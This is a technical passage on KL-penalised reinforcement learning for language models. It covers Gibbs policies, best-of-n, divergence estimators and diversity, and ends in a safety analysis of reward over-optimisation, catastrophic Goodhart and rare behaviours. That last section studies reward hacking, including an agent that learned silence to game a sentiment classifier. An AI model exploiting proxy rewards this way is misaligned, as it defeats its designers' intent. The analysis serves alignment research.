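A small rise in β increases the penalty on the policy's existing divergence from the reference policy. The policy also adjusts, but because it was already optimal, the adjustment has no first-order effect on V.

Finally, KL equals λE[r] − log Z. Differentiating by λ gives E[r] + λVar(r) − E[r], or λVar(r), a result that *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves for a single state with a bounded Q-function. In terms of β,

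dKL/dβ = −Var(r)/β³

Dividing the reward's derivative by the KL divergence's derivative gives dE[r]/dKL = β. The temperature is therefore the rate at which expected reward increases with KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves slightly further from the reference gains reward at a rate of 0.1 per nat.

### The reward–KL frontier

Unless every response has the same reward, the reward variance is positive and KL falls steadily as β rises. KL approaches log(1/P) as β approaches zero, and zero as β becomes very large, where P is the reference policy's total probability of giving a highest-reward response. Each KL budget between these limits corresponds to exactly one β.

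The Gibbs policy also has the highest mean reward of any policy with the same or lower divergence from the reference. A policy with a higher mean reward and no more divergence would score higher on E[r] − β KL, which is impossible because the Gibbs policy maximises that expression. A designer can therefore set either the penalty per nat, β, or a limit on the divergence and reach the same family of policies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the curve of best reward against divergence as the target of many RL training methods. Its slope at each point is β, so the curve flattens as β falls and the divergence grows.

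A single β is the right choice when the limit is on the average divergence across many prompts. The policy then diverges more from the reference on prompts where doing so raises the reward more. Limiting the divergence on each prompt separately would require a separate temperature for each. The same issue arises in robust control. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) models an imagined adversary that shifts the transition probabilities within a KL limit. This limit applies to each state-action pair, so each pair has its own temperature.

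Near the reference, the variance hardly changes from its reference value, Var_ref(r). The reward gained is then about Var_ref(r)/β, and the divergence is about Var_ref(r)/(2β²), an approximation that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). Eliminating β gives

reward gained ≈ √(2 · Var_ref(r) · KL)

A policy can raise expected reward by about √(2 · KL) standard deviations, where KL is its divergence from the reference policy in nats. Half a nat therefore allows a gain of about one standard deviation, and two nats allow about two. The formula is exact when rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) derives a related upper limit of √(2K · KL), where the constant K bounds the spread of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, K can be 1/4, so a policy one nat from the reference can gain at most 0.71.

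### A sweep over the two-step tree

In the two-decision tree, choosing A earns a reward of 0.5, B then C earns 0, and B then D earns 1. The reference policy reaches D in 1% of episodes. The Gibbs policy changes with temperature as follows.

| β | Probability of B | Probability of D after B | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 10.0% | 10% | 0.460 | 0 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 23% | 0.480 | 0.010 | 0.471 |
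| 0.5 | 6.3% | 45% | 0.497 | 0.034 | 0.480 |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 94% | 0.556 | 0.25 | 0.506 |
| 0.1 | 62.3% | 99.96% | 0.811 | 2.24 | 0.587 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 0.998 | 4.56 | 0.770 |
| near 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4.61 | 1 |

As the temperature β falls, mean reward rises steadily, but the probability of B first drops below its reference value of 10%. It reaches a minimum of 6.25% at β ≈ 0.46, returns to 10% at β ≈ 0.23 and passes 50% at β ≈ 0.11. Someone who tested only temperatures above 0.3 would conclude that optimisation moves the agent away from B.

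The derivative of a response's log-probability explains the reversal:

d log π*(y)/dβ = −(r(y) − E[r])/β²

As β falls, a response gains probability if its reward is above the policy's current mean and loses probability if it is below. A's reward of 0.5 is above the reference policy's mean of 0.46, so A gains probability at first, mostly from the response "B then C". Once the mean passes 0.5, at β ≈ 0.46, A starts to lose probability. The response "B then D" has the highest reward, so its probability rises throughout, but it starts so low that the rise is barely noticeable until β is small.

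The transition is also abrupt. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.025 nats of KL divergence, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 2.0. The increase is greater at low temperatures because 1/β³ is larger there and the reward variance peaks near β = 0.11, where rewards of 0.5 and 1 are about equally likely. This change would be hard to predict from a few tests at high temperatures.

The square-root formula is fairly accurate even here. With a reference variance of 0.0234, it predicts a gain of 0.021 at β = 1 (the true gain is 0.020) and 0.32 at β = 0.1 (the true gain is 0.35).

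### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling increases reward without training by drawing n responses from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest reward. It has no temperature, but n similarly controls the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference.

If no two responses have the same reward, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank the responses by reward and let u be the fraction of the reference's probability that lies below a given response. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n, so

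KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. When samples can tie, these values are upper bounds. In the tree, the best of 100 samples has a divergence of only 2.30 nats, because most of the samples are A and therefore tie.

Best-of-n can come close to the frontier. In the tree, best-of-4 earns a reward of 0.520 at a divergence of 0.116 nats, where the Gibbs policy earns 0.525. Best-of-100 earns 0.817, which matches the Gibbs policy to three decimal places at the same divergence.

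Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for a single draw with continuous rewards, the best-of-n and Gibbs policies are identical only if the shortfall from the maximum reward follows an exponential distribution under the reference. The matching temperature is then the mean shortfall divided by n − 1, so if responses fall short by 0.9 on average, best-of-10 is the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1. In a corresponding example with d equally likely outcomes, they show that the divergence between the two policies shrinks roughly as 1/d².

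They also prove that the divergence between best-of-n and the Gibbs policy, divided by the length of the text, goes to zero as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, that the reward is a sum over neighbouring positions, and that n grows exponentially with length. The total divergence can still grow, and a reward model that scores a response as a whole doesn't satisfy the assumption that the reward is a sum. The required n is also large. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response needs about 22,000 samples.

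The number of samples required limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt when there are no ties, whereas training can move a model that far without generating extra responses at each use. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so their scale doesn't matter, and n is easier to interpret than β.

### Setting the temperature

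The simplest approach is to fix β before training and try several values. Published values vary widely, partly because algorithms scale rewards differently. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.1 on one it solves 1% of the time. A β of 0.04 therefore acts like 0.02 on the easier problem and 0.004 on the harder one, and these effective values change as the model improves.

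In their 2019 work on GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues also used a controller that adjusts β to reach a target KL divergence. After each batch, it computes the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 15, β rises by 2%. Even at this maximum rate, β takes about 35 updates to double, which keeps noisy measurements from causing large swings. A KL target doesn't depend on the units of the reward, but it has to be attainable. In the tree, no optimal policy exceeds 4.61 nats, so a target of 6 would make the controller lower β indefinitely.

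The later version of soft actor-critic sets a minimum entropy instead of a KL target. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) rederives the method as a constrained problem in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its average entropy at each step at or above H₀. The temperature is the multiplier on that constraint. It rises when entropy is below H₀ and falls when entropy is above it. H₀ is commonly set to minus the number of action dimensions, which is possible because a continuous distribution, unlike a discrete one, can have negative entropy.

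The researcher You argues that the original method contains an error, because the constraint adds β(H − H₀) to the objective at each step, while the published Bellman equation adds only βH. In You's view, the omission would cause too much exploration when H₀ is positive and too little when it is negative. But in a task of fixed length, the missing term shifts the Q-values of all actions by the same amount, which leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. The omission should therefore matter mainly when the agent can end an episode early or prolong it. You's evidence is a comparison on a pendulum task with one random seed, so it doesn't settle the point.

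Designers can also change the reference during training. Some versions of GRPO periodically replace it with the current policy, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's weights. The model's distance from its starting point can then keep growing, as with Zhang's KLPO.

Monitoring the divergence in each round can easily miss this. In the tree, two exact rounds at β = 0.2, with the reference reset to the new policy in between, produce the Gibbs policy for β = 0.1. The measured divergence is 0.25 nats in the first round and 0.71 in the second, a total of 0.96, but the final policy is 2.24 nats from the original reference because KL divergences along a path do not add up to the divergence between its ends.

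### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Since 2025, much work on reasoning has trained models on problems where a program can check the answer, and some of it sets β to zero, removing the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, does this, following DAPO, a 2025 training system by Yu and colleagues. The argument is that the penalty stabilises ordinary RLHF but limits the search for new reasoning strategies, and that over long chains of reasoning it is unnecessary and may do harm.

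Another reason to drop the penalty is to save memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the standard PPO method keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model. If a checking program replaces the reward model and GRPO's group averages replace the value model, the reference is the only extra model left. The developers of the reasoning model *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference together didn't fit on their two H100 GPUs, so their choice isn't evidence that training works better without it.

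In theory, a small penalty should hardly restrict a model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal policy answers correctly at least half the time if the reference policy's chance of success is at least about exp(−1/β). At β = 0.04, this threshold is one in 72 billion. The policy's required divergence from the reference can also be small. Raising accuracy from 30% to 90% takes at least 0.79 nats, the divergence between two coins with those probabilities. Tan and Hong prove a similar relation for an idealised training path, along which the gap to the optimum depends only on the current and target accuracies.

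So if the penalty does hold back reasoning, it probably does so by affecting the path that training takes. A real network can't raise the probability of right answers without also changing its style, length and choice of words, and the penalty applies to all of these changes. The penalty can also affect the optimum itself when the difference in reward is small. Suppose answering quickly gets 0.1 more reward than answering slowly, but the reference policy answers quickly only once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 0.04, the penalty for always answering quickly is 0.04 × log 1000, or 0.28, which is more than the 0.1 gain. *Learning When to Think* describes a problem of this kind, since its base model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early.

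In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty (β = 0) collapsed on tasks with a single reward at the end, and its error rose during training. The researchers used β = 0.04 to compare GRPO fairly with their own method. They trained the models from scratch, so the penalty was for moving away from the policy that had generated the latest data, rather than from a pre-trained model. The penalty mattered because they used each batch for several updates.

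Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found something similar when the models generating text lagged behind the model being trained. They trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown with three different amounts of lag, and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with one. When training without a penalty was unstable, a suitable penalty for diverging from the reference, here the initial model, stabilised it, even with β as low as 0.005. When they trained on freshly generated text, however, performance improved as they lowered β.

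*Where to Look* (2026) reports the opposite trend on a task where a model has to move to a target viewpoint. The model reached the target in 24.8% of trials before GRPO, 15.0% after training at β = 0.05, and 9.4% after training at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the decline but didn't prevent it. A looser penalty helps when the training signal improves performance on the task, but otherwise it makes the results worse.

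Most of the evidence for keeping a penalty concerns training stability, and a recent copy of the policy can often serve as the reference for that purpose. Shah and colleagues cite a finding that regularly resetting the reference closes the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. Much of the case for dropping the penalty concerns using the original model as a permanent reference, so the two positions can both be right about reasoning tasks. It remains unclear from either how much protection a permanent reference gives when the reward is flawed.

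### Errors from estimating the divergence

Training programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Let u be π_ref/π, the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Three estimates are common:

- K1 = −log u
- K2 = ½(log u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 is the plain log-ratio, which can be negative for a single token. K3 is never negative, and many practitioners prefer it because it usually varies less. K1 and K3 give the true divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, but K2 does not.

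Training uses the gradient of the divergence estimate, and this gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is right on average. Changing the policy's weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each sampled response and how often the policy produces that response. A program that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency. If the program instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it on fixed samples, it captures only the change in the log-ratio.

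For example, a policy might give two actions probabilities of 90% and 10% where the reference policy gives each 50%. The table gives the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of the favoured action. A positive gradient means that training pulls the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimate | Average value | Gradient, in the loss | Gradient, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
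| K1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| K2 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| K3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

Putting the K1 estimator in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. Putting K3 in the loss, which GRPO popularised, gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which in this example is twice as strong as the correct gradient. Putting K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the opposite divergence, so in this example the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

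Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems at β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss was unstable at some temperatures and otherwise behaved much like training with no penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

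Some of this advantage may reflect a weaker penalty. The two versions have different optimal policies at the same β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under the opposite divergence, the optimal probability of each response is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference is right half the time and β is 0.1, this optimal policy is still wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% for the Gibbs policy. Lowering β improved both versions in the experiments, so a fairer test would compare them at equal divergence.

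*EMA Policy Gradient* shows that K2 in the loss has the right gradient for each token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) recommends K2 after finding that K3 caused sudden spikes in the gradient. It applied the estimates to whole sequences, where u is the exponential of a sum over many tokens and can become very large. This may be why K3 was unstable there but stable in the loss for Shah and colleagues, who computed it token by token.

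If the penalty is only in the loss, even a correct gradient for each token omits that token's effect on later divergence from the reference. Each token helps determine which texts the model will have to continue, and therefore how far it will have to depart from the reference there. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds a separate term that credits each token with this effect. Soft values include it automatically. In the tree at β = 0.1, an agent that ignored the later penalty for choosing D would value B at almost 1 instead of 0.77, and would pick it 94% of the time instead of 62%.

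### Loss of diversity

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. This is partly because, at low temperatures, the optimal policy turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two responses 2.6 × 10⁴³ times more likely, even if the reference policy gives them equal probability. The odds stay within 10 to 1 only if the rewards differ by no more than 0.0023. A learned reward model is unlikely to be that precise, so its errors could determine which of several good answers the model usually gives.

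When one response has a higher reward and the other a higher reference probability, the two are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switch between them at β = 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the likelier region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

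Their broader claim, that KL-regularised RL is "designed to mode collapse", also covers tasks where every right answer earns the same reward. In the earlier example of two correct answers, the odds between them stay at the reference's 9:1 at every temperature. The word "collapse" is misleading here, because the optimal policy keeps the reference's imbalance among right answers without increasing it. If a trained model is less varied among equally rewarded answers than its reference, the cause must be in the training process, such as the sampling noise that Huang and colleagues analysed.

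When several answers earn the same reward, a tiny penalty also has a very different effect from no penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any positive β selects a single optimal policy. This policy keeps the right answers in the same proportions as the reference policy does, whereas at β = 0 a policy that always repeats one right answer is also optimal. Without a penalty, nothing in the training objective prevents this loss of variety, although the starting point and the size of each update may still preserve some.

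GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Among the responses above a quality threshold, MARA picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor. Every other response above the threshold then receives the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to its own. If the reference policy gives two right answers probabilities of 9% and 1%, each has a reward of 1, and β = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22, and the optimal policy gives both answers the same probability. They report that MARA improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

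The exact optimum of this modified reward is uniform over every response above the threshold. That suits a problem with a few distinct solutions. But for long texts, there are far more awkward or rambling ways to reach a right answer than natural ones, and a checker that tests only the final answer would accept them all. MARA gives its largest bonuses to the texts that are least likely under the reference policy, which removes much of the protection for fluency that the penalty was meant to provide. In practice, the effect is limited because only responses the model samples can receive bonuses.

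## What closeness to the reference policy protects against, and where it fails

The safety argument for the KL penalty has three premises:

- The proxy reward is accurate for responses like those the reference policy gives.
- The reference policy behaves acceptably.
- A small KL divergence keeps the trained policy near the reference.

If all three assumptions hold, raising the proxy reward through training should also raise the true reward. But they are more plausible for typical responses than for rare ones, and training makes a rare response common if its proxy reward is high enough.

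### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

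The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This decline is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score fitted these curves, where a and b are constants for each proxy:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times (e²) on the reinforcement learning curve. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

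Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given divergence didn't measurably change. The policy settled at a smaller divergence, which they compare to stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold grew. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and PPO already limits each update, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that the penalty leads to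 better responses than early stopping does.

The right amount of divergence also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one may not suit the other. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

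Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failure outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score them higher. The policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

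One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy moves. Under the fitted curve, splitting a total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the gold score. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same across stages and that the stage distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

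### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant, and the data reveal nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Combining this with the square-root limit from the previous section gives

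gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget in nats. Up to a constant factor, a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve this, even with noisy labels. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence brings no further gain, and doubling the data raises the useful budget by only about 0.69 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. Nobody knows the right p for a real dataset, so the formula describes how a budget should grow but doesn't supply the budget itself.

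Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each, using n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

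The model explains only why the gain levels off. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so the true reward equals the proxy reward on average under any policy, and extra divergence adds nothing but does no harm. Real reward models aren't this well calibrated far from their data. The tests also only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy, so they don't show how a trained policy behaves once it moves beyond those samples.

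### Rare but very large errors

A small average error near the reference policy isn't enough for safety if a few responses have enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. They prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

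The construction makes the most overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. A policy could follow the reference 99% of the time and otherwise give responses with errors above 1,000. This adds about 15 points to the mean proxy reward, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 attempts, the gain is still about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in its mean over the reference policy's vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

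If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a stronger penalty doesn't help. The average of exp(reward/β) in the soft-value formula is then infinite at every β, so there is no Gibbs policy and the regularised objective has no maximum. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same construction needs about 10 nats of KL divergence to gain 10 points of proxy reward, so the penalty does limit the gain.

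Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's mean true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. Because of independence, exp((true reward + error)/β) is a product of two independent factors, so the Gibbs policy reweights the true rewards exactly as it would with a perfect proxy, as long as the averages are finite. Some of the divergence comes from selecting for error, but this doesn't lower the true reward.

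Even an unbiased proxy can fail if its error is not independent of the true reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has a large random error only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Nearly all responses with very high proxy scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the mean true reward of the responses above it approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores come mostly from responses whose true reward is near 1.) They think that some kind of dependence also explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

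To see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03, so using these sequences was not an efficient way to exploit the reward model.

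These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a problem for the two models, but they can't rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed reward doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed. Other sources of reward, such as trading profits, are heavy-tailed by nature. Capping the reward removes the mathematical problem, but a trading agent would then ignore the difference between large losses and ruinous ones.

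### How little divergence a rare behaviour needs

A bounded reward still doesn't mean that a small KL divergence keeps every behaviour rare. Suppose the reference shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its responses, and training raises this to q. If nothing else about the responses changes, the divergence over the whole response is

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Any other way of reaching q has at least this divergence. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million responses under the reference policy and in half of all responses after training, the first term is 6.56 and the second is −0.35, so the divergence is about 6.2 nats.

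| Probability under the reference | Raised to 1% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

Divergences of this size occur in practice. For example, Q♯ moved one model 8.7 nats from its reference on mathematics problems. A divergence that large can't by itself rule out harmful behaviour, though it doesn't show that any occurred.

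The change can be hard to see in an average divergence. Averaged over a 1,000-token response, 6.2 nats is about 0.006 nats per token. If the behaviour is possible for only one prompt in 100, the mean divergence over all prompts is about 0.06 nats per response.

The reward needed is also small. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.69 points over everything else raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million under the reference policy to 50% under the optimal policy. In the Bayesian terms of Korbak and colleagues, that advantage is enough evidence to overcome a very sceptical prior.

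For a KL limit of 10 nats to guarantee that a behaviour's probability stays below 1%, its probability under the reference must be less than about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A KL limit therefore restricts how much the policy as a whole can change, but gives almost no protection against a specific rare failure. Even the values in the left-hand column of the table are worrying if a single occurrence would be disastrous.

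### When the reference imitates someone trustworthy

The usual reason for trusting a reference policy is that it learned from people who behave acceptably. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this trust doesn't carry over to a policy trained to stay near the imitation. (Their lead author is not the Cohen who developed Soft Policy Optimization.)

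One problem is the direction of the divergence. Imitation learning makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator has to give reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but it can give a little probability to things the person would never do. Suppose a person never takes some action, while the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. If they otherwise match, KL(person ‖ imitator) is only about 0.001 nats. For a trained policy identical to the imitator, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite.

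Cohen and colleagues show that the problem is worst in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person's behaviour and gives less prior weight to hypotheses whose shortest programs are longer. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will start maximising the agent's reward.

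The second program is longer than the first only by the length needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If this takes Δ extra bits, the new hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Past behaviour can't reduce this ratio, because the two hypotheses agree about everything that has happened so far. When the event occurs, an agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward maximisation with a total divergence of roughly Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 20, the ratio is about one in a million and the divergence is roughly 13.9 nats, however long the agent keeps maximising reward.

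Collecting more data helps very little. It can only make new events familiar, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation, with the language model Mixtral 8x7B as both the student and the agent's reference policy. A separate classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The policy's architecture enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

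With 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent established the pattern. After a few silent exchanges, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model the better teacher 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85% against the 10-nat agent.

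In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the fraction of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. A limit on the average divergence per token would therefore allow more of this behaviour in longer episodes.

Cohen and colleagues think a teacher would keep answering with silence in far fewer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations, so the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. They didn't measure this frequency. The experiment also doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because silence would be simple under any reward. But it shows that reinforcement learning can turn a simple, unlikely pattern into the model's usual behaviour within a moderate KL budget.

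The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. With high probability, the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses. When it is, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person.

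The cautious imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a human for help. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. The imitator also wouldn't remove the problem in the table above, because a policy can stay close to a person who does something harmful once in a million times and still do it often.

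### What the penalty guarantees about reward errors

There is a guarantee for errors of limited size. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as maximising the worst-case reward when an imagined adversary can change the rewards within certain limits. In a single decision, let e(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with negative values for increases. The adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

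Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(e(a)/β) ≤ 1

The adversary's most damaging choice against a policy π is e(a) = β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)], whose average under π is the KL penalty. For the optimal policy, e(a) is the soft advantage, so subtracting it from the reward leaves every action with a reward equal to the soft value.

In the earlier example at β = 1, the weak, fair and good answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the soft value was 0.77. The adversary lowers the good answer's reward by 1.23 and the fair answer's by 0.23, and raises the weak answer's by 0.77. The policy's mean reward is then 0.77, and no permitted change can make it lower.

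The limit doesn't allow the adversary to lower some rewards without raising others, but a proxy may overrate one response and be right about the rest. The same algebra covers this case. If e(a) is now the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, then any policy satisfies

mean true reward ≥ mean proxy reward − β KL − β log E_ref[exp(e/β)]

For the optimal policy, the first two terms on the right add up to the soft value. The last term has the same form as a soft value, with the error in place of the reward.

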